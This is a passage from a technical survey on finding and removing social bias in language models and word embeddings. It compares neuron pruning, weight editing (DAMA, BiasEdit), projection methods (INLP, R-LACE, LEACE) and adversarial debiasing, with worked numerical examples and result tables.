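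Other results fit this picture once we account for where in the sentence the researchers measured. Vig and colleagues found the neurons with the strongest effect in the word vectors and the first layer, but they had changed neurons only at the profession word, and replacing that word's whole initial vector is the same as replacing the word. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced bias in GPT-2 medium and found that early feed-forward blocks mattered most at the words naming a group, while upper layers mattered at the word just before the stereotyped term. A plausible reading is that early layers attach associations to "nurse", attention heads in the middle carry them along the sentence, and later layers turn them into a pronoun, so the bias has no single location.

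In newer models, too, the information is easiest to read well before the layers where it has most influence. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Their probes distinguished stereotyped answers from correct ones best in the middle layers. The estimated influence on the output peaked in the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth later. Some of that gap is expected, because there is no layer after the last one to undo a change made there.

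Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons that react when a prompt names a different social group. They fed models pairs of prompts, such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and the same sentence with "Muslim", and scored each neuron by how much its value changed. In all 30 combinations of three small models, two languages and five kinds of bias, the last layer had the highest average score. It held 79–94% of the 200 most reactive neurons in Salamandra-2B but 37.5–69% in Llama-3.2-3B. Of the five kinds of bias, gender produced the weakest reaction. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a different method, integrated gradients, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, and also found most bias neurons in the top two layers.

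The scores in *Fairness Pruning* are raw differences, so a layer whose neurons have larger values would score higher even if it were no more sensitive to the group. Which layers score highest also depends on the step of the computation being measured. When Martra and colleagues measured an earlier step inside the same feed-forward blocks, the scores often peaked in the middle layers.

### Splitting a representation into features

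A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a representation as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and to rebuild the original from them. Training usually keeps most features at zero for any input, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. On the biographies task, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found some features that detected "he" or female names and others that responded to medical or academic terms. The researchers could not interpret the individual neurons they examined for comparison.

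This makes possible a simple repair called SHIFT. An engineer trains a profession classifier on data in which gender predicts profession, inspects the features it relies on, and sets the gender-related ones to zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure for biographies of professors and nurses, and scored each repair by the share of lost accuracy it recovers on balanced data. If the biased classifier were right 60% of the time, one trained on balanced data 90%, and the repaired one 84%, the score would be (84 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.8. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a related method and reported gender leakage near the 50% expected on balanced data, with profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's.

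Removing features from a language model that generates text has been less successful. Tumurchuluun and colleagues picked features that distinguished stereotyped answers from alternatives. Of the 139 features with a published description, 123 matched the kind of bias they were chosen for. But when the researchers set features to zero one at a time, the bias went up about as often as it went down. Across four sets of autoencoders, the share of removals that lowered it ranged from 43% to 63%. Removing features linked to disability increased the bias on average in one set and reduced it in another. No feature had a stable effect across kinds of bias, and only 6–18% had a stable effect across languages.

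Removing many features at once can do more damage. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Farrell and colleagues on making models forget topics. In that work, changing several features together had side effects at least as large as those of existing techniques.

### Why removing the parts rarely removes only the bias

Redundancy is one obstacle. Suppose any one of three neurons is enough to make a model choose "she". Removing just one changes nothing, so each looks unimportant when tested alone, even though the three together determine the answer.

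Martra and colleagues saw a possible case of this in Llama-3.2-1B. One neuron reacted to religion more than any other, scoring 32% above the next. Setting it to zero changed the model's overall bias scores by about a tenth of a percentage point, and five of nine test prompts still produced exactly the same text. The researchers conclude that the rest of the network makes up for the missing neuron. Alternatively, the neuron may never have had much influence, since their score measures how strongly it reacts, not how much it affects the output.

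Removing more neurons had larger but erratic effects. The table gives religious bias scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the context may or may not give enough information to answer. A positive score means the model's answers tend to follow the stereotype, and a negative score means they tend to go against it.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Bias when the answer is open | Bias when the context settles it |
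|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

The neurons clearly affect the bias, but removing them does not reliably reduce it. The score used to select them ignores the direction of a neuron's effect, so the selected set probably mixes neurons that promote the stereotype with neurons that counteract it. Removing five neurons made a story about a police officer and a Black man less violent, but also added hostile neighbours to a story about a Latino family.

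Suppressing only the neurons that push towards the stereotyped answer seems to help. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) suppressed small groups of these neurons and reported less stereotyped behaviour with minimal loss on software-engineering tasks. Martra and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to this method of selecting neurons.

A second obstacle is that the same components also carry ordinary knowledge. Removing a model's stereotype about nurses should not stop it from identifying a sister as female. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a test with prompts for both stereotypes and factual gender, and looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce at least 80% of a model's behaviour on a task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for guessing gender from a stereotyped word fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts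 where a pronoun gives the gender.

They then zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions. On stereotyped prompts, the stereotyped answer's share of the probability fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. The opposite gender's share fell too, and the probability shifted to neutral words such as "person". On factual prompts, the correct answer's share fell from 91.5% to 79.9%, and in about one in ten of these prompts the correct gender was no longer the model's top prediction.

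A developer could easily miss this damage. The same removal slightly lowered the preference for stereotyped words on StereoSet, a common bias benchmark, from 65.3% to 62.6%, but StereoSet does not test whether the model gets factual gender right. Similarly, *Fairness Pruning* reports that Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.5% of its performance on average after losing 5 or 20 neurons, but the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, not facts about the groups concerned.

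Different biases share neurons as well. In the Llama models that Martra and colleagues studied, the overlap figures imply that any two kinds of bias shared between a third and a half of their most reactive neurons. In Salamandra-2B, removing neurons selected for age or gender also shifted the scores for religion.

### DAMA: changing the weights of a few layers

An editor can also change a layer's weights so that it stops producing a certain kind of output, instead of switching neurons off. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this with a method called DAMA. For each stereotyped prompt, they worked out which output of a feed-forward block would make the model continue with "he", "she" or "they". They then used partial least squares, a statistical technique, to find the directions in the block's output that best linked the prompts to these pronouns. To remove those directions, they multiplied the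 block's output weights by a matrix. This is a form of projection, which the next section explains. In LLaMA 7B, they removed 256 directions from each of layers 21 to 29. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

The table shows the coefficients s and f from their equation before and after the edit, along with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

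| Model | Stereotype (s) | Factual gender (f) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

Before the edit, the stereotype for "lifeguard" added 0.6 × 0.235, or 14 percentage points, to the lead of "he" over "she" in the 7B model. After the edit, it added nothing. But the edit also cut this model's factual coefficient by 88%, so a word that is male by definition, with a meaning rating of 1, added only 4 points instead of 32. In the larger models, both coefficients fell by similar proportions, for example by 60% and 50% in the 30B model. The edit mostly made the models less sensitive to both stereotypical and factual gender, although the researchers had chosen the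 layers partly because they seemed to carry less factual gender.

Some of the stereotype also remained in other tests. On WinoBias, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, DAMA reduced the 7B model's accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 40.3 to 31.5 points. The researchers also tried MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts, but it barely changed the bias for professions it had not been given. They tried a light form of fine-tuning too, which reduced the bias less than DAMA on most measures and nearly doubled the perplexity. *Dual Debiasing* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a successor to DAMA that tries to separate the directions for stereotypes from those for factual gender and erase only the stereotype directions.

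### BiasEdit: training a network to make the edits

In BiasEdit, a small editor network computes the change to the weights. It uses triples of sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". The editor receives the gradient, which indicates how each weight affects the loss, and outputs an adjustment to the last part of the feed-forward block in one to three layers. The loss that trains the editor is

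KL(S, A) + KL(A, S) + λ · KL(M before, M after)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and S, A and M are the model's probabilities for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless sentences. The first two terms push the model to treat "soft" and "determined" alike. The last one penalises changes to how it treats "fish", and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

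In Llama 3 8B, the share of gender items on which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. For race it fell from 65.0% to 53.5%. The edit also reduced language ability, although Xu and colleagues describe it as having "little to no impact". In the gender test, the model's ranking score, which is how often it ranked meaningful sentences above meaningless ones, fell from 95.8% to 82.4%. Its average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2% across a sample of edits. The last term of the loss prevents much worse damage. Without it, the ranking score of GPT-2 medium fell by 52 to 62 points.

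The editor also computed its edits from the test sentences, so these scores may overstate how well the edits work on other sentences. Results were mixed when synonyms replaced the tested words. After editing, Llama's preference for racial stereotypes fell from 58.8% to 53.5%, but Mistral 7B's preference for gender stereotypes rose from 48.2% to 58.2%, which is further from 50%.

### Whether the place to look is the place to edit

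Finding where a model stores a fact helps little in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing results with the success of edits to the same layers and found a correlation near zero for several editing methods. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a component is enough to bring an answer back. Editing that component removes the answer only if the model needs the component to produce it, and in a redundant network a component can be sufficient without being necessary. An edit in a later layer can also block information that arose much earlier.

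There is less evidence on bias, but it supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues traced bias in GPT-2 medium mainly to early feed-forward blocks. Yet editing the upper blocks did less harm to the language ability of the models they tested, especially Mistral and Llama 3. Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that a feature's layer explained almost none of the variation in whether removing it raised or lowered bias (R² below 0.0016).

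DAMA is a partial counterexample, because it worked on layers that tracing had pointed to. Tracing also suggested that LLaMA's last layers tend to counteract the stereotype, and when Limisiewicz and colleagues extended the edit to the final two layers, both bias and perplexity got worse. But in their main comparison they always started at the same layer and varied how many layers they edited after it, so the comparison doesn't show whether editing the early layers would have worked as well.

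## Removing a direction from the representation

DAMA changes a layer's weights so that the layer can no longer produce certain directions in its output. An engineer can instead remove the directions from the vectors without changing the weights. This doesn't require access to the network that produced the vectors, so it works on word vectors downloaded from the web as well as on a network's internal representations. The oldest version of this method removes a single direction.

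### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, which the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. The vectors completed the analogy in the title. They also placed "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" among the occupations closest to "she", and "captain", "architect" and "philosopher" among those closest to "he".

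The researchers took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences would be identical if gender were all that separated the words, but they vary, partly because some words have other uses, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore computed the first principal component of the differences, the single direction that accounts for as much of their variation as possible, and found that it accounted for most of the variation.

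They called this direction g and scaled it and all the word vectors to length 1. The dot product w · g then shows how far a word leans towards one gender, and its absolute value measures what they call direct bias. Across 327 occupations it averaged 0.08. To remove it, they replaced each word vector w with

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The subtraction removes the part of w that lies along g, and the division restores the length to 1. Suppose w · g is 0.28 for "nurse" (an invented figure). The rest of the vector then has length 0.96, because 0.28² + 0.96² = 1. The subtraction changes the 0.28 to 0, and the division stretches the rest from 0.96 to 1. Mathematicians call the subtraction a projection, because it moves each vector to the nearest point on the flat surface perpendicular to g.

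Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "brother", keep their gender. A second step adjusts pairs of such words so that the words in each pair differ only along g. Afterwards "babysit", which has no component along g, is exactly as similar to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". The adjustment also deletes real differences between the words, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" doesn't share.

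### What the projection leaves behind

After the projection, every treated word has a direct bias of exactly 0, whatever else its vector contains. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to one another. For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They called this indirect bias but did not measure how much of it remained across the vocabulary.

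Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, did measure it, both in the projected vectors and in a second set, GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2018. The training for GN-GloVe pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop.

For the first test, Gonen and Goldberg chose the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", leaving out words gendered by definition. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without labels, to split the 1,000 words into two clusters. For the second test, they took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them to predict whether a word had leaned male or female, and tested it on the other 4,000. For the third, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned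 male, and correlated that count with the word's own bias before debiasing.

| Test | Original vectors | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match former bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on former bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

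Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the association tests by Caliskan and colleagues, using first names because the debiasing methods had already dealt with words like "girl" and "brother". Male names were still significantly closer to career, mathematics and science words in both sets of vectors, although the science result for the projected vectors was only just significant (p = 0.047).

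The projection changes so little because the similarity of two words is a sum over all 300 dimensions, and g is only one of them. Its contribution is (w · g)(v · g), which is 0.0064 for two occupations with the average bias of 0.08. If their similarity was 0.500 before the projection, it is 0.497 afterwards. For two words with a bias of 0.3 each, it would fall only from 0.50 to 0.45. Gender can make up most of a weak similarity, as with "receptionist" and "softball", but most words keep their old neighbours. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

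A classifier can learn gender bias even without the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men. It could learn to reward some words typical of men's résumés and, because similar words have similar vectors, also reward others that were not in its training data.

The clustering figures overstate how much of the remaining information is about gender. The 1,000 words come from the two ends of the gender scale, which also differ in subject. The male end includes "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the female end includes "sew", "watercolors" and "diets". Sports words would cluster together even in a language community without gender stereotypes. In *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023) found that k-means sorted 15,000 words from the two ends of GloVe's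 gender scale with 100% accuracy before any debiasing, and they attribute this to the way researchers select the words. A method that merged the two clusters would have to delete a good deal of legitimate knowledge about sport and sewing. But a hiring program can use a subject that correlates with gender as a proxy for it, which can do the same harm as using gender itself.

### Letting a classifier choose the directions

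Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their ten word pairs by hand, but Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It then replaces every vector x with x − (x · u) u, where u is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length 1. The classifier's weighted sum is now 0 for every input, so it makes the same prediction for all of them. INLP repeats both steps on the projected vectors until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the attribute's most common value.

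Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of projection to GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the projected vectors still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this, since the method only protects against linear classifiers.

The method can also protect a deep network. An engineer trains the network as usual, freezes every layer below the final one, projects the vectors that enter the final layer, and retrains only that layer.

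An invented example shows why one round is often not enough. Each person has a vector of two numbers, and women's average is higher than men's by 1 in both. Overall the two numbers are uncorrelated, but the second is noisier, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. A least-squares classifier therefore gives the second number a quarter as much weight as the first, and u points along (1, 0.25). Projecting out that direction shrinks the difference between the group averages from (1, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.71), which is about half as long and which the next classifier can still use. A second round would remove the remaining difference, but it would also remove all other information, because the vectors have only two dimensions.

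Removing the direction (1, 1), which is the difference between the averages, closes the gap in one step and keeps the other dimension. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, as measured by the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on the word association test, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already stopped working. The researchers therefore doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias, and those rounds may just remove more information of every kind.

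*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced R-LACE, which looks for a small set of directions by setting up a game between a linear predictor and a projection matrix P:

min over θ, max over P: sum of loss(z, θ · Px) over all examples

Here z is the attribute, such as gender, and θ holds the predictor's weights. The algorithm alternates between adjusting θ for some steps to predict z better from the projected vectors and adjusting P for some steps to make the prediction worse. P may remove only k directions, often just one. Exact projection matrices are hard to reach by small steps, so the algorithm allows P to remove directions partially during these adjustments and rounds it to a true projection at the end. The network that produced the vectors stays frozen. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the method to nonlinear features of the vectors.

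### LEACE and the condition of equal averages

Both INLP and R-LACE search for directions by training classifiers. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that no search is necessary. They proved that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction exactly when every group has the same average vector. This holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimise.

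One half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that replacing several scores with their average never raises the average loss if they all have the same correct label. A linear predictor's average loss on women is therefore at least its loss on women's average vector, and likewise for men. If the two average vectors are the same, the predictor does no better than a constant that gives everyone the score of that shared average. The other half shows that if the averages differ, adding a small weight along the difference to the best constant prediction lowers the logarithmic loss, so some linear predictor does better than any constant.

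Many edits make the averages equal, including the single projection above. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

In this formula μ is the overall average vector. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales the vectors until all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x. With two groups it simplifies to

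r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. LEACE thus moves each vector along δ. As *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out, δ is the only direction that a single projection can remove to achieve this protection. What LEACE chooses well is how far to move each vector.

In the example with two numbers, let a and b be a person's numbers minus the overall averages. The ordinary projection subtracts 0.5a + 0.5b from both numbers. LEACE subtracts 0.8a + 0.2b from both, because the first number predicts gender better. Both edits make the averages of men and women equal, but LEACE changes the numbers less, with an average squared change of 1.6 compared with 2.5 for the ordinary projection.

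Belrose and colleagues compared the three methods on the biographies task, using vectors from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. Only LEACE brought a linear gender probe down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but was about a hundred times slower. The difference in unintended damage was clearest in an experiment on parts of speech, where 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some linear information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

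They also used LEACE to remove information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models, editing each layer in turn because an edit in one layer changes the vectors in the next. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that also makes the averages equal but ignores correlations between the numbers in a vector, raised the loss to 3.24. A researcher who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

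The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the averages. New data will have slightly different averages, so a linear probe may still detect the remaining difference.

### Four points with equal averages

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. For example, if two people in group A have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two people in group B have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the average of each group is (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, and a small neural network can learn that product. Patterns like this can explain how a network still recovered gender for 85% of words after INLP.

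Even a linear rule can do better than guessing, despite the theorem that no linear predictor beats a constant. The rule "group A if the sum of the two numbers is above 1" is right about (1, 1) and both members of group B, and wrong only about (−1, −1). Its accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem concerns loss, which depends on how confident a predictor is. Always answering 50% gives a logarithmic loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per person. The rule can be turned into probabilities by using the sum minus 1 as the log-odds of group A. The three people it gets right lie 1 unit from the threshold, and each has a loss of 0.31. The one it gets wrong lies 3 units on the wrong side and has a loss of 3.05. The average loss is 1.00, which is worse than always answering 50%. Scaling down the log-odds reduces the average loss but never brings it below 0.69.

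This affects how to read probe results, because most linear probes are logistic regressions, which minimise the logarithmic loss. On these four points, such a probe would make the same prediction for every point and score at chance, so an auditor would miss the rule that is right three times out of four. *Null It Out* defines guarding by accuracy and *LEACE* defines it by loss, so a representation can meet the *LEACE* definition even when a linear classifier can still predict the protected attribute from it with better-than-chance accuracy.

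### What a later classifier can reveal

Engineers usually erase an attribute so that a classifier trained on the edited vectors, for example to predict professions, will not reveal it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examined when this works for log-linear classifiers, which turn weighted sums into probabilities as the final layer of the biography network does. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the output of a classifier with two labels does not reveal the erased attribute, but showed that a classifier with more than two labels can reveal it.

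The four points illustrate both results. Even with two labels, guaranteeing demographic parity requires some assumption beyond equal averages, since the threshold above violates parity by giving its positive label to half of group A and to nobody in group B. Equal averages do guarantee that both groups have the same average *score* before anyone applies a threshold.

With several labels, suppose the four points belong to four professions. A linear classifier can identify every profession correctly by computing the scores x + y, −x − y, x − y and y − x and choosing the highest. The first two professions contain only group A and the other two only group B, so the predicted profession reveals the group with certainty. This is possible even though no linear predictor of the group could lower its loss by using the vectors, because choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step.

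Retraining the later classifier also undoes some of the benefit. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates across professions. Applying LEACE cut this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. The vectors were still just as well guarded, but the new classifier had found other features that help predict professions and work better for one gender.

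### Gender within a single profession

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned in *Null It Out* that gender could be unreadable across a dataset as a whole but still readable among nurses alone. To address this, they suggested training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. In October 2026, Pont and Garth reported how large this problem can be in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*.

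They took the biographies of surgeons and nurses, computed BERT vectors and reduced each vector to 128 numbers. To match the erasure methods, they tuned each one until an ordinary linear probe scored below 10 on gender, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score of 10 corresponds to 55% accuracy averaged over men and women. They then trained a separate linear probe for each profession, and a neural network on both professions together.

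| Vectors | Linear probes within professions | Nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.6 | 98.9 | 96.8% |
| INLP | 77.6 | 93.6 | 71.7% |
| R-LACE | 95.0 | 98.0 | 76.6% |
| LEACE | 95.1 | 98.1 | 76.6% |

After LEACE, someone who knows that a biography belongs to a nurse can still tell the person's gender with about 97.5% accuracy, using only a weighted sum. INLP leaks less, probably because it removes more directions, but it also reduces accuracy the most. Methods that target nonlinear information can do better than the last two rows. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes on the biographies came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of always guessing the more common gender.

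Surgeons and nurses are an extreme pair, since about 88% of these biographies fit the stereotype of a male surgeon or a female nurse. On the DIAL tweets, with the mention task, LEACE reduced the score within task labels from 61.8 to 38.1. This is a larger reduction, but the score is still far above the matched level of 10.

A simplified version of the surgeons and nurses shows what goes wrong. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for profession (1 for nurses, −1 for surgeons) and one for gender (1 for women, −1 for men). There are as many men as women, 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons. One might expect LEACE to delete the second number and keep the first. But that would leave women with a higher average than men on the first number, since more of them are nurses. LEACE has to close this gap as well, so it deletes the second number and subtracts 0.8 times the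 gender value from the first:

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

The average is now 0 for both women (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8) and men. But the number that used to encode only the profession now also encodes gender. Among nurses, anyone above 1 is a man, and among surgeons, anyone below −1 is a woman. A nonlinear probe can learn which of the four values belong to women and which to men, without being told the profession.

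The table also suggests why profession accuracy dropped by 20 points. Female nurses and male surgeons make up 90% of the people, and their vectors are now only 0.4 apart. Real vectors contain noise, so a linear classifier will often confuse the two.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a better eraser cannot avoid this conflict. Suppose that men and women had the same average vector within each profession. In the example, the average vector for women would then be 90% of the nurses' average plus 10% of the surgeons', and the average for men would be the reverse. These two can be equal only if nurses and surgeons have the same average, and then a linear classifier can no longer use the vectors to lower its loss on professions. So whenever the task and the attribute are associated, an edit that keeps linear information about the task must also leave linear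 information about the attribute, either overall or within some task label.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used for the edit, had an AUC of exactly 0.5, the value for guessing. On new images, an attacker who knew the diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.77 with a nonlinear probe, down from 0.87 before the edit, and 0.61 with a linear probe. Only 34 images in each test set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the figures for that group are uncertain.

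The same researchers changed LEACE to make the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. In the surgeon and nurse example, this version would leave the profession number as it was and change the gender number to 0.8 for every nurse and −0.8 for every surgeon. Anyone could still guess gender from profession with 90% accuracy, but the vectors would not improve that guess. On the X-rays, a linear classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.91 on the original vectors, 0.73 after ordinary LEACE and 0.87 after the changed version. The attacker who knew the diagnosis did equally well against both edits, because neither removes nonlinear information.

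## How adversarial debiasing works and how it can fail

Most of the methods in the previous section edit the vectors of a trained network and remove only information that a linear classifier can use. Adversarial debiasing instead trains the network together with an adversary and penalises the network when the adversary predicts the protected attribute well. The adversary can be nonlinear, so in principle the method can also remove patterns that a projection leaves behind.

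### Three networks and two losses

An encoder turns an input, such as a biography, into a representation h. A task classifier predicts the label, such as a profession, from h. The adversary also receives h and predicts the protected attribute, such as gender. Each prediction has its own loss, again the average of −ln p for the correct answer. Training looks for a solution to

min over encoder and classifier, max over adversary: L_task − λ · L_adv

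Because of the minus sign, maximising over the adversary means making its loss as small as possible. In practice, training repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of examples through all three networks and compute both losses.
2. Adjust the classifier to lower L_task and the adversary to lower L_adv.
3. Adjust the encoder to lower L_task and raise L_adv.

The number λ sets how much task performance the encoder gives up to make the adversary worse. If λ is 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder's training. If λ is 2, a change that raises the adversary's loss by 0.1 lowers the encoder's total loss as long as it raises the task loss by less than 0.2.

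Ordinary training software moves every weight in the direction that lowers a single loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a simple way to make this software do all three steps at once, by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward pass, this layer leaves h unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the adversary learns normally but the encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed.

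Suppose increasing one encoder weight would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.2. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so training lowers the weight. With λ = 2, it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so training raises the weight, even though this raises the task loss.

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on one collection of images to work on another, not to make it fairer, so their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. A network trained on plain handwritten digits recognised 57.5% of digits blended into colour photographs, and 81.5% after adversarial training. Since an untrained adversary sends back mostly noise, they raised λ gradually from 0 to 1, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through.

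Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness, for example to hide gender while predicting income. They trace adversarial learning back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and say they were inspired by *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a 2015 follow-up to Ganin and Lempitsky's paper. They update the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next, instead of reversing gradients in a single pass. Their method can also include a decoder that reconstructs the input from h. Without a decoder or a task, the encoder could satisfy the objective by giving everyone the same vector.

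The method is still in use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses gradient reversal in networks that predict hiring scores from biographies, and tunes λ for both accuracy and fairness.

### An adversary that sees only the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell gave the adversary the model's prediction instead of its representation. Training aims at demographic parity if the adversary receives only the prediction. Adding the true label changes the aim to equalized odds, because the adversary then gains only from what the prediction reveals about the attribute beyond what the label reveals.

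They also changed how the predictor learns. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

g − (projection of g onto a) − α · a

where α plays the part of λ. Suppose g is (3, 4), a is (0, 1) and α is 1. Without the middle term the result is (3, 3), and a step against it would lower the adversary's loss, which helps the adversary. The projection of g onto a is (0, 4), so with the middle term the result is (3, −1), and a small step against it raises the adversary's loss.

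Zhang and colleagues tested the method on UCI Adult, a dataset of American census records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their predictor was a logistic regression, and sex was one of its inputs. Debiasing for equalized odds lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5% and changed the error rates as follows:

| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
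|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

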